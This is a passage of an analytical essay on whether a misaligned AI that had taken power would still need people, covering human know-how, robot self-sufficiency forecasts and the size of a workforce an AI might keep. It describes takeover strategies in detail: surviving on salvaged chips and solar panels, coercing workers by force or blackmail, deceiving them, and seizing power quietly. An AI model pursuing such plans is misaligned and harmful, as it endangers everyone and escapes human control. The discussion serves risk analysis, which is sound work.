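All this assumes that somebody could make an AI curious in the intended way. Human curiosity is particular. As the LessWrong post puts it, people care far more about what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie than about the electrons in a carbon atom. Anyone who could reliably train that taste into a machine could presumably train it to care about people instead, so a misaligned AI would probably be curious about people only by luck. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt that it would be. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. An AI could likewise learn about the world without anything like fascination.

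### Advice from unlike minds

People might also be worth keeping as advisers. Minds that think alike tend to make the same mistakes, so an AI might gain from consulting minds unlike its own. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get more diverse advice by designing a wide range of AI minds, which would also use less energy than people, though they give no energy figures. Schmidhuber estimates that a brain uses only about thirty watts, but he notes that keeping the rest of the person alive takes much more.

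Having independent errors matters more than having a wide range of minds, and people may have an advantage here. Suppose an AI designs a thousand advisers, each with an average squared error of 1 on some question, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a designer. Averaging their answers reduces the squared error to about 0.5, and adding more such advisers hardly reduces it further. Now add one person whose errors are independent of theirs. If the person is as accurate as a single AI adviser, the best weighted average has a squared error of about 0.33. If the person's squared error is 100, the best weighted average still has a squared error of about 0.498.

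So an independent outsider can help an AI of roughly equal accuracy but adds almost nothing to one that is far more accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap to be wide, and they cite chess, where a person and a program together now play worse than the program alone. How far this holds in other work is an empirical question. An AI could also reduce the correlation by training its advisers on separate data or letting them evolve in separate simulated worlds. But it might not know which of its own assumptions to vary, and I think that is the best reason for it to keep some minds it did not design.

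### Free people, a sample or records

Even an AI that wanted to study humanity might not need to keep much of it. If it wanted to know what people had been like, records might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves our brains in amber or keeps a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. If it wanted to know how human bodies and minds work, it could study a sample. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then rely on simulations, perhaps with simulated humans as simple as the citizens in the game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

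Some questions can only be answered by studying free people, because captives mostly show how people behave in captivity. To find out how a language changes over two centuries, or what millions of people will invent when nobody tells them what to work on, an AI would have to leave a large society alone and preferably unaware that it was being watched. This version of Dekan's argument offers people the most. But a careful researcher with one undisturbed society would soon want another to compare it with, and the discussion under Dekan's essay includes the idea of thousands of planets populated by real people under artificial skies. An AI that wanted to learn how people cope with poverty or disease would also have a reason to let both continue.

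Killing everybody also cannot be undone, so an AI unsure what it will want to know in a thousand years has some reason to keep its options open, even if people bore it now. That reason is strongest when keeping the option takes few resources, and keeping a world of eight billion people would take more than necessary. Some frozen embryos, a good library and a machine that could raise children might be enough.

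## The reply that the need would soon end

An AI that needs information people have may not need to get it from them. People learned to make chips and treat diseases by trying things and watching what happened. A machine that could learn this way as well as people do could get the same information itself.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) notes that people have gone to the Moon and built billion-dollar companies without angels assigning tasks and keeping the project on track, and expects groups of future AIs to manage equally well without people. The analogy suggests that the need for human knowledge could end, but not when. An AI might end it by learning trades from the people who practise them, running its own trials, or choosing technology simple enough to need little inherited know-how.

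### Learning trades that people want automated

Cotra argues that companies would train AI systems in chip workers' unwritten skills because automating the work pays. For the need for those workers to end soon, this would also have to happen quickly, and Cotra gives reasons to think it would in the post that introduced her idea of self-sufficient AI. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. Their industry has a culture that welcomes new technology, and it is less regulated than industries that deal mainly with consumers. If a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of the work. She therefore doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities.

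Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation. In the Asterisk conversation, he describes factories where a cheap specialised robot, bolted to the floor, does most of a job while a person brings it parts and repairs it. A company can automate 95% to 99% of the work this way, hire people for the rest and expand the operation. Replacing the last person might require a far more expensive robot, so he expects people and robots to work together on most tasks for a long time.

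This could preserve much human know-how, because the last 1% of a job is often the part where something has gone wrong. But an AI could acquire that know-how while companies still employed the people who had it. A technician who repairs a robot in front of its cameras is also showing it how to do the repair. After a thousand such repairs, the company might still need the technician for the manual work but no longer need much of the technician's knowledge.

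### Learning without a teacher

An AI that only copied people would never know more than they do. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI will soon exceed this limit. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Silver led the work at DeepMind on an AI that mastered the board game Go. They think that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. No training set contains a theorem that nobody has discovered. They expect future systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that a system produces by acting and observing the results.

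Silver and Sutton's argument also applies to human feedback. When an expert reads a cake recipe and rates it, the system learns what the expert expects to taste good. If the expert doubts a strange recipe that would make an excellent cake, the system can never learn that the recipe is good. A rating from someone who has eaten the cake avoids this problem because it measures a result. Silver and Sutton call such signals grounded rewards. Many of them don't require a person. For example, an AI looking for a stronger material can measure how much force a sample withstands.

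They support this with a thought experiment about the history of science. An AI trained to reason like the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. More human reasoning from the same period would not have corrected either explanation. People got past these ideas by making hypotheses and testing them, and an AI would have to do the same. If that is right, access to the world matters most for new knowledge, and people are only one way of getting it.

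Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people are part of the world an AI learns from. Someone has to taste a cake or report whether a headache has gone. Their list of possible rewards includes sales, exam results, likes and income, none of which would exist without a human society. But error rates, energy consumption and speed would still exist, and an AI would need these measurements to make chips or generate electricity. So learning from experience could replace human judgement in most of the work that keeps an AI running. It could not replace people as a source of information about people, but that information would matter little once people were gone.

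Experience takes time to collect, though. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug needs real-world trials, which can't be completed overnight, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. Suppose that getting a production line to work takes 2,000 trials of one day each. A single line would need about five and a half years. A hundred lines could finish in 20 days if no trial depended on another. But if the trials have to come in 200 rounds, because each round's results determine what to try next, the work takes at least 200 days however many lines there are. An AI that reasons better than people might need fewer rounds, but each round would still take at least a day.

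Because trials slow an AI down, it has a reason to value people who have already done them. An engineer who says "we tried that in 2019 and it cracked" saves it a round of testing. But people can save it only so many trials, and robot-run laboratories would let it do the rest without human labor. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes Silver's attempt to go further, at a company that trains systems by reinforcement learning without starting from human data.

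Byrnes expects the learning itself to be fast. On this view, an AI is generally intelligent because it can work out things it doesn't know. Eight billion people share basically one design of brain, and nobody has to develop a special brain for a person who wants to do industrial design. A person piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours. Byrnes thinks a future AI would learn in the same way, without a human or a machine having to run a research project for each new job. He doubts that today's language models can develop into such a system and expects a different kind of AI, more like the brain, probably within 5 to 25 years.

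Byrnes illustrates the speed with a large group of AIs that have never heard of cryptocurrency. They spend a day reading about it and playing with the code, which for them is like months or years of study, and end up understanding it better than any expert. This is an unusually easy case, because almost everything about cryptocurrency is in documents and software. The laser builders of the 1970s also had documents but couldn't build the laser from them, and an AI learning their trade would have spent most of the day waiting for equipment.

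### Starting again from salvage

Perhaps an AI could avoid most of the waiting by using what people left behind. In the discussion beneath *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI about as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots can salvage more chips and panels to run copies of the AI, and assemble more robots from scrap for those copies to control.

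Byrnes argues that nothing essential would break for a long time. Solar panels can last 30 years, and by his account graphics chips can last for decades, much longer than the five to seven years Heninger allowed for a processor, especially if the AI takes care to keep them clean and cool because it can't yet replace them. The robots could find usable chips in every house on the street and, he thinks, hundreds of millions more in large data centres. The robots wouldn't have to be sophisticated either. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, and one robot could repair another.

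How well this works depends on how fast the robots multiply. If their number doubled every six months, two robots would become about two million in ten years. If each doubling took two years, reaching that number would take 40 years, and the original solar panels would be well past their expected life by then. It also depends on how much hardware a mind needs. Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip would be enough for an AI as capable and fast as a person. In that case, 300 million salvaged chips would support 300 million such minds. If each mind needed 10,000 chips, they would support only 30,000.

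Eventually the AI would have to make its own chips, and Byrnes's best point may be that it could design a simpler supply chain for this. Today's is complicated because companies designed it to make chips cheaply in enormous numbers. The most advanced factories print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that very few people know how to build. Drawing the patterns with a beam of electrons gives finer detail, and Byrnes thinks the machines for this are vastly easier to make, but they work very slowly. No company would fill a square kilometre of warehouses with millions of them to compensate, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might.

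If so, much of the know-how that TSMC worked to move to Arizona concerns equipment that this AI would never use. The AI would still have to learn to purify silicon, etch it and deposit thin layers of material on it, because drawing the pattern is only one part of making a chip. Building millions of electron-beam machines would also require its own know-how, including tricks that nobody has written down. But the AI could take working machines apart, and it could keep failing for years while the salvaged chips lasted, so the deadline in Heninger's argument is much less strict.

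One reader objected that the AI would run out of electricity long before then. Power grids would collapse within days of everybody's death, generators would break down within weeks or months, and without power the AI could build nothing. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He granted that this is not completely trivial, since many home systems are wired to shut down when the grid does. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer or the AI could get around that with car batteries, some wire and the electronics already attached to the panel.

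The reader then conceded the main point. He had not realised that the AI ran on its own solar power, and he agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. Byrnes had already granted that it would be a long while before the AIs could run a semiconductor supply chain, and that the sudden death of everybody was a simplification and not necessarily realistic. They still disagreed about how long an AI would need to reach this position. The reader still held that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy for people to stop mattering, and that the years this takes are valuable to those trying to prevent a takeover.

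The scenario is most fragile at the beginning. With only two robots, one bad fall might leave no robot able to make repairs, and a robot built from scrap may be clumsier than the one that built it. An AI could reduce this risk by first getting a few thousand good robots in place, and Byrnes assumes some preparation, though "very little". Another participant in the discussion suspected that a hostile AI would find it easier and quicker to persuade people to let it have robot mines and factories. So an AI that could probably survive on salvage might still prefer to wait for people to build it something better. If it did strike early, it would be accepting the risk of losing human know-how it still needed.

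More exotic technology might make even a simplified chip industry unnecessary. Byrnes argues that because brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers in vats from plants and oxygen. In Asterisk, Cotra imagines AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that enough intelligence would eventually discover such technology, but thinks it might take decades. An AI taking this route would need much less human knowledge and much more research of its own, since nobody knows how to build such machines.

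### Cotra's milestone and the two forecasts

Cotra defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that, if every human suddenly died, could keep making more copies of itself until growth reached hard physical limits. The infrastructure includes the chips the systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

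This would require the AIs to repair and eventually replace everything they depended on. At first they might make room for extra copies of themselves by running more efficiently on the hardware they had, but those gains would run out. Then they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for them. As they grew, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would require them to discover science far beyond what people know.

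The milestone depends on what people have let AIs do as well as on what AIs can do. If people still built and maintained the power plants, an AI capable of that work might not get enough robots running before the electricity failed. Cotra adds that it might find a creative solution, and Byrnes's scenario suggests one. If Byrnes is right, an AI with a few robots and a street full of solar panels would already be self-sufficient, even if nobody had automated the mines or factories. He expects AIs to be able to survive without people almost as soon as any AI has human-like general intelligence.

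*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) was an early attempt to estimate when an AI could survive without people. It listed 21 technologies the AI would need, including self-repair, a sustainable energy supply and the ability to make its own spare parts, and used language models to rate how hard each would be. It concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at the technology levels of the time, but that human help could shorten this considerably. The ratings are weak evidence about engineering, but they suggest that the date depends on how much people help.

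In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In Asterisk, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Much of the gap comes from robots' bodies. Lee calls the human hand miraculous, with its many touch sensors and precise movements, and says that robots can dance more easily than they can pick up something fragile. As Collier, the interviewer, recalled it, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no existing sensors could record the sensations that guide a human hand. She also gave the usual answer, that robots could use other sensors instead, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what their cameras miss. But Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly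 because they have bad brains. If so, better AI could make much better use of the bodies that companies already build.

Lee considers reliability and repair at least as important. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body with the right inputs can work for decades. Suppose that companies build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. If the robots never break, their number will reach a million during the seventh year. If each one works for only a week before a motor in its elbow wears out, and nobody can repair it, a million will not be working at once until the fourteenth year.

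Lee accepts that once a good robot is in production, people can predict fairly well how its cost will fall. He thinks repairability is much harder to forecast, and he gives examples from his reporting to explain why. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software was handling 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

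Cotra expects larger gains in how fast AI systems learn and gives more weight to the chance that they invent a radically new technology. Lee thinks self-sufficiency might never come, because the human body may have advantages that steel and plastic cannot match. A cut finger heals, for example. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

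Lee and Cotra would both track the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee would focus particularly on cost and repairability. He would see a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were fairly clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still built few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential. Cotra would also count specialised robots, as long as they were taking over more of the work. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for a couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

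Cotra would most like somebody to map the whole industry that AI depends on and count how many people could die without affecting it. She guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she would track that number as it shrinks. The count would be more useful if it also recorded why each person mattered. For example, the only technician who knows how to stop a machine from jamming should be counted separately from someone who carries boxes to it.

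For an AI with goals that extend over thousands of years, 50 years of dependence may not be much worse than 10. This reply therefore doesn't depend on Cotra's forecast being right. If Lee's median is right, the need still ends within the lifetimes of many people alive today.

### Whether knowledge or labour stops mattering first

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robot bodies. In Asterisk, Cotra cited a tweet in which Lee said he would not be surprised if AIs had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but that they would lack enough bodies. Lee also treats tacit knowledge as an obstacle, but most of his 50 years is time spent waiting for robots, which should temper any comfort a reader takes from the figure.

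Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that she expects AI to overtake the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. Such systems could then use human labour to build robots. She thinks those robots might be doing all the work of making more AIs, from gathering raw materials to repairing chip factories, within perhaps a year or two. Lee allows for a longer gap, agreeing that AIs might be able to direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do at a reasonable cost.

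So informational dependence will probably end first, though not all at once. An AI could outperform every expert who works at a screen and still not know how a technician tells by touch that a fitting is loose. It would have to learn such things through robots, or by watching and instructing people as they worked. Some of this know-how might therefore remain useful until robots could nearly replace the people who had it.

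In the interim, an AI would need people mainly for physical work. It would still have reason to keep workers alive and to maintain the farms and hospitals that keep them fit to work. It would have much less reason to keep universities open, or to let people choose what to investigate, because it could make discoveries by itself. Individual workers would also lose leverage. An engineer who is the only person able to fix a machine can stop the factory by refusing, but not if the AI can guide anyone else through the repair over an earpiece.

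This period would last a year or two if Cotra is right, with people building their own replacements throughout, but it could last for decades if Lee is right. Slow progress in robotics would then keep a great many people useful, and probably alive, for much longer, but it would do little to preserve a society in which they find things out for themselves.

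## The reply that a small controlled workforce would be enough

Even if Lee is right that machines will need people for another fifty years, they won't need all eight billion. They will need the people whose work keeps the AIs running and learning, plus the farmers, doctors and teachers who support those people. An AI that had taken power could keep this group working and lose nothing it needed if everyone else died or lived under guard.

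This reply denies premise 4, that a few people could not keep up the supply of information. It claims that the workforce an AI needs is much smaller than humanity, and that the AI could keep that workforce going after a takeover. The reply needs both claims, because a thousand indispensable engineers would be no use to the AI if they would rather die than work, and a workforce of seven billion, even an obedient one, would be more or less human society.

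Neither claim depends on when the need ends. If there were some skill that machines could never learn, the need for people would last forever, but an AI could meet it by keeping ten thousand people who had the skill, and later their descendants. If AIs instead needed the whole modern economy and everyone in it until robots replaced the last worker in 2040, a small workforce would be useless before then, even though the need would end soon. In practice, the number of people an AI needs will probably shrink before it reaches zero, and a small workforce could cover the last few years.

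The reply removes one reason for an AI to spare the people it doesn't need, but it doesn't show that the AI would kill or imprison them. In the notes that Redwood Research published, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. So even a weak motive of another kind might be enough for the AI to spare them, unless killing them made the takeover itself easier.

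### Hands, know-how, judgements and ideas

How small the workforce could be depends on what the AI would use it for. Some workers would supply only manual labor, perhaps wearing a camera and an earpiece while the AI told them which bolt to loosen. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* includes directing people in its description of powerful AI. These workers would need food, shelter, medical care and somebody to raise the next generation, but not long training or colleagues who understand the job. They would be easy to replace, so they would have almost no leverage.

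People with specialised knowledge are harder to replace, and they depend on far more people and institutions. In 2010 the novelist Charles Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain a technological civilisation. In the extract reprinted as Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he imagines a niche with only 500 specialists, where 20 new people must be trained each year, as well as future trainers. The trainees need schooling beforehand and real work to learn on. Even in a compound where everybody was well fed, a trade could die out because too few young people entered it before the experienced workers stopped working.

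An AI might also want people as raters, or as informants who report on themselves. How much contact with society they need depends on the question. Someone living under guard can say for decades whether a cake tastes good or a headache has gone. A doctor who grades medical summaries needs medical training and regular contact with patients. Someone asked how families in Lagos choose a school has to live among such families, and their answers will be out of date a few years after they leave. An AI that had taken power would have no customers to please, so it might want far fewer raters and informants than there are now.

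Originators, the people who come up with new ideas, need the most support, including colleagues to argue with, instruments, libraries and students. They are also hard to identify in advance. An AI could round up the thousand scientists with the best records, but those are the people who made the last generation's discoveries. Some of the people who would make the next ones are still at school, and others work in fields nobody yet thinks important.

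One person can do several of these jobs. A technician who repairs a pump does manual work, knows how that pump tends to behave, and may one day think of a better seal. If the AI keeps her only for the manual work, it may lose her knowledge and ideas without noticing.

### How many people

Cotra, who guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, argued in the Asterisk conversation that the risk of a takeover depends greatly on whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. An AI could perhaps find five hundred workers among its admirers, but to get twenty million it would have to win over or fool whole industries and the governments that regulate them.

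Cotra asked Lee about an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee thought such an arrangement might be possible a decade or more before full automation, but he expected it to take tens of millions of people and hoped they would not put up with it. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the odd jobs the robots could not. Lee still thought thousands were too few.

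Lee's main reason was that the work is spread across many places. People fell trees, climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. Somebody has to be there for the 1% of such a job that a robot can't do. If a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee was not sure whether this would require millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people, but he was confident that they could not all live in one place.

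Lee also pointed out that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could replace them with poor-quality humanoid robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing them. If so, the stage that worries Cotra most, when an AI needs only a few people, might be short. The number of people it needs could fall slowly from tens of millions to hundreds of thousands, then drop quickly to zero.

Nearly all of Lee's examples involve physical work, though. The person at the Chilean mine has to be there, but would not need to know much about mining if a good enough AI were giving them instructions. An AI could need far fewer people for their knowledge than Lee's total, and that number would shrink each time the AI learned a trade.

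Stross gave higher figures, but they count everyone in a society that maintains all of today's technology. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes a range from 100 million to about one billion, the upper figure covering roughly the populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* finds no reason to think that a billion would be too few. The technology Stross considered includes civil aviation, whose specialities alone might occupy half a million people, but an AI would not need holiday flights or most consumer goods.

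A misaligned AI might also accept a much smaller economy. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in automating an industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely produce something without people, and output collapses. At "parity", removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, because their work no longer justifies the effort of managing them or the cost of feeding them. Before supremacy, how many people an AI needs depends on how much output it is willing to lose. If ten million workers kept its factories at full output and 100,000 kept them at a tenth of that, a patient AI with no rivals might settle for the smaller workforce.

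Even Stross's upper estimate leaves seven billion people whom the AI would not need, so the necessary workforce is probably much smaller than humanity. It is much less certain that an AI could control that workforce, because tens of millions of people spread over every continent are hard to guard. *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, goes further and argues that neither humans nor the AI could safely turn on the other. Advanced chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. By the blogger's count, ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, which depend on a functioning economy and human cooperation. The count may be rough, but a takeover that cut trade between these firms would stop chip production even if every engineer survived. However, the firms would not necessarily have to know that they were cooperating with the AI.

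### Force, pay and deception

An AI could keep people at work by force, by paying them or by deceiving them, and each method suits different work. Force, meaning the threat of harm to people who stop, works best on those who supply only manual labor, because the AI can check their work through a camera, for example by seeing whether a bolt is loose. It works less well on people whose knowledge the AI lacks. A technician who says that a machine needs two more days of adjustment may be telling the truth or stalling, and an AI that could always tell which would hardly need the technician. An AI could also threaten people remotely. One reader of Understanding AI imagined an AI breaking into someone's email and blackmailing them into doing things in the physical world.

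An AI could pay workers more easily before a takeover than after one. The same reader pointed out that anybody can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in other cities, and an AI could do the same. After a takeover, money would be useful to workers only if they could still buy things with it, so the AI would have to keep shops, farms and factories running for them. If it controlled all the food and offered meals in return for work, the offer would be hard to distinguish from a threat.

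People who are deceived can work for the AI without knowing it. Another commenter described an Amazon warehouse under the control of a hostile AI. The staff already pick and pack items as the system directs, so they would have no way to tell that anything had changed. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, imagines an AI that wants more electricity, chips and rare earth minerals, and persuades people that providing them is their own idea. Stock jokes that people are already doing this, often late into the night and for little money. Lee's point that workers would figure out they were building a robot army doesn't apply here, because making chips would look like ordinary work to them.

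Some people might also help an AI knowingly and gladly, as Cotra's willing defectors would. An AI would not need to hold willing workers captive, whether or not they know whom they are serving, so the Chilean miner could go home every evening. This largely answers the objection that the workforce is too scattered to control, since employers already get scattered people to work by paying them.

But willing service is much harder to get after a massacre. If the AI had killed seven billion people, it could hardly hide this from the survivors, many of whom would have lost their families. Few would work for it willingly, so it would have to rely on force, or on pay that amounted to force. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period. An AI that wants a large and willing workforce therefore has much more reason to take power quietly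 and leave most people's lives largely unchanged than one that could manage with a few thousand captives. That would save a great many lives for as long as the AI needed the work, though it would do nothing to protect people's control over their own future.

### A town of 50,000

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI has taken power and keeps a single town of 50,000 people it chose for their skills. Everyone lives to 80 and works for 40 years, so about 25,000 people are working at any time and about 625 children are born each year. If 10,000 of the workers feed, house, treat and teach the town, 15,000 are left to work for the AI.

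The town could supply manual labour, but only locally. Fifteen thousand people with earpieces could look after several large factories and the power stations that served them. They could not also work at distant sites, such as a mine in Chile, so robots would have to do all the work there, including the awkward 1%.

The town is probably too small to preserve the necessary know-how unless the AI has already learned most of it. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, producing chips involves more than a thousand processes, and some chips need up to 500 specialty chemicals. If 15,000 people were spread evenly over a thousand processes, each process would have 15 specialists and get a new recruit about every two years and eight months, and nobody would be left to make the chemicals. Fifteen specialists might be enough while little went wrong, but one bad winter of flu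 could leave nobody to teach the next recruit. If the AI had learned nine-tenths of the processes before it took power, each of the remaining hundred could have 150 people and almost four recruits a year, which looks much more workable.

The townspeople could judge food, report pain and take part in trials of drugs for common illnesses. Only about five of them would have a disease that affects one person in 10,000, too few for most trials. They couldn't tell the AI how people live elsewhere, but it would need that information only if people still lived elsewhere.

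New ideas would be the hardest to sustain. The AI could fill the town with outstanding researchers, who might keep making discoveries for some years if they were willing. But their successors would be the best of only 50,000 people, rather than the best of eight billion. The town might even lose skills it began with. Farrell (2010) connects this danger with Stross's question in *The Tasmania Effect*, but cautions that the idea seems to rest more on models than on evidence.

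If one town is too small, the AI could keep a thousand. They would hold 50 million people, which is in line with Cotra's guess about today's workforce and only about 0.6% of humanity. The AI could put some towns beside the mines and teach each trade in several places, so that a single epidemic could not wipe out a trade. But it would then be running something like a medium-sized country, whose people would have to exchange goods and apprentices between towns and tell one another what had gone wrong.

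## How much AI systems still learn from people

The minimum size of a controlled workforce depends on how much AI systems can already find out without people. Developers and outside researchers spent much of 2026 measuring this, and their results vary sharply by type of work. AI wrote a proof that mathematicians had wanted for more than forty years, but agents with six days and thousands of dollars to spend could not write an acceptable paper about AI.

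### The trade in human judgement

A developer can train a model to write software by running its code against a set of tests. No comparable test exists for advice to a patient with chest pain, so developers pay experts to write grading criteria, often called rubrics. A doctor might award ten points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and three for asking when the pain began, and deduct six for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A second model checks each of the first model's answers against the criteria and adds up the points. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, as it does with code that passes its tests.

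A doctor writes the grading criteria once, and a second model can apply them to a million answers. But once every answer earns full marks, the scores no longer show which answer is better. And if the model being trained has found a way to score points without helping the patient, more training reinforces this. In either case, the developer needs a doctor again, probably a more skilled one, because an average doctor would miss many of the remaining mistakes.

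Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for such work, has grown fast. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts Mercor's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $2 billion in June 2026. These gross figures include the money Mercor pays its experts. Its actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 70% more than in the whole of 2025. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese AI developers as clients.

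This growth in spending is evidence against the reply that AI systems will soon stop needing people's knowledge. Developers are buying more of professionals' time even though they have every reason to replace it with something cheaper. However, the spending measures what a little extra human judgement is worth to a company competing for customers, not how well its models would do without it.

The number of people involved supports the other reply, that a small controlled workforce would be enough. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but Mercor's revenue could pay for only a small fraction of them to work full-time. If customers paid an average of $100 an hour, $2 billion in annual revenue would cover 20 million hours, the full-time work of about 10,000 people, whom a town of 50,000 could supply. Mercor has competitors, but even if the whole industry were ten times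 Mercor's size, it would need only about 100,000 full-time workers.

That calculation understates how hard it would be to confine the experts. A radiologist who works five hours a week for Mercor may spend another thirty-five reading scans in a hospital, and that practice keeps her judgement worth paying for. An AI that still wanted her judgement in ten years' time would also need the hospital and its patients.

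A misaligned AI might not want a human expert's judgement. Foody, the head of Mercor, writes that professional work depends on knowing how a task gets done and how a particular company does it, and that no model inherently has either kind of knowledge. But an AI that had taken power would have little use for a bank's rules about how to address its customers. Foody also believes that demand for expertise compounds as models improve. He has a commercial interest in that view, although Mercor's revenue so far supports it.

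Mercor is also turning some of this knowledge into a form that AI systems can use without consulting people. Earlier in 2026 it bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Once an accountant has explained how the books should balance, a model can practise balancing them indefinitely. Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

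Judgement about research is harder to turn into criteria. Anthropic researchers built a test of it by having a model write proposals for AI safety studies and asking experienced safety researchers which of two proposals was better. Carrying out every proposal would have been too expensive, so these preferences served as the correct answers. The test has 92 pairs, and its makers estimate that another expert would agree with the answers 77% of the time.

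Even a perfect score would show only that a model shared these researchers' taste. A model with better taste would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks, so human preferences alone cannot show when people have become unnecessary.

### Training without human examples

AlphaZero could learn chess and Go from the rules alone because the rules determine each game's result without a human judge. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same idea to reasoning. One language model sets and solves its own small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will print, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model also earns a reward for setting puzzles that it solves only some of the time, which discourages puzzles that are too easy or too hard. It trained on no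 human-written puzzles, yet at coding and mathematics it outperformed similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of them.

Unlike AlphaZero, however, the model had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it generated its first puzzle. *Absolute Zero* therefore removed people from only one stage of training, and the later work has the same limit.

A model learns slowly when the only feedback is whether its answer was right or wrong. If it writes 300 lines of code and the program fails, it can't tell from that result which line was at fault. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the other information that a computer returns, such as an error message. The model reviews its attempt alongside the error message, and training moves its first attempts closer to what it would have written with that hint. The method, called SDPO, needs no stronger model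 as a teacher and no human corrections. *Self-Distillation Zero* does something similar with only a pass or a fail. The model answers, revises its answer after seeing the result, and then learns to produce the revised answer on the first try. Two small open models, with about four and seven billion parameters, improved by at least 10% on mathematics and coding tests.

These models still depended on people, who wrote the text they were first trained on and had to provide problems whose answers a machine could check. A model also cannot improve indefinitely by studying its own output. *Denser ≠ Better* found that SDPO, one way of doing this, did not stop a model from forgetting older skills and could make its performance collapse on unfamiliar material.

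Developers also use one model's output to train another. According to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with human feedback, AI-generated data has replaced or expanded much of the training that comes after a model first learns from human text. This worked only once models were about as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones were too unreliable to write or grade the data. Models now need such data to reach the frontier.

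Some of what newer models learn from older ones began as human judgement. A doctor's view of what makes a good answer can pass through three generations of models without anybody consulting the doctor again. The newer models are still learning from people, but an AI takeover would not interrupt this kind of learning.

### Proofs that nobody had written

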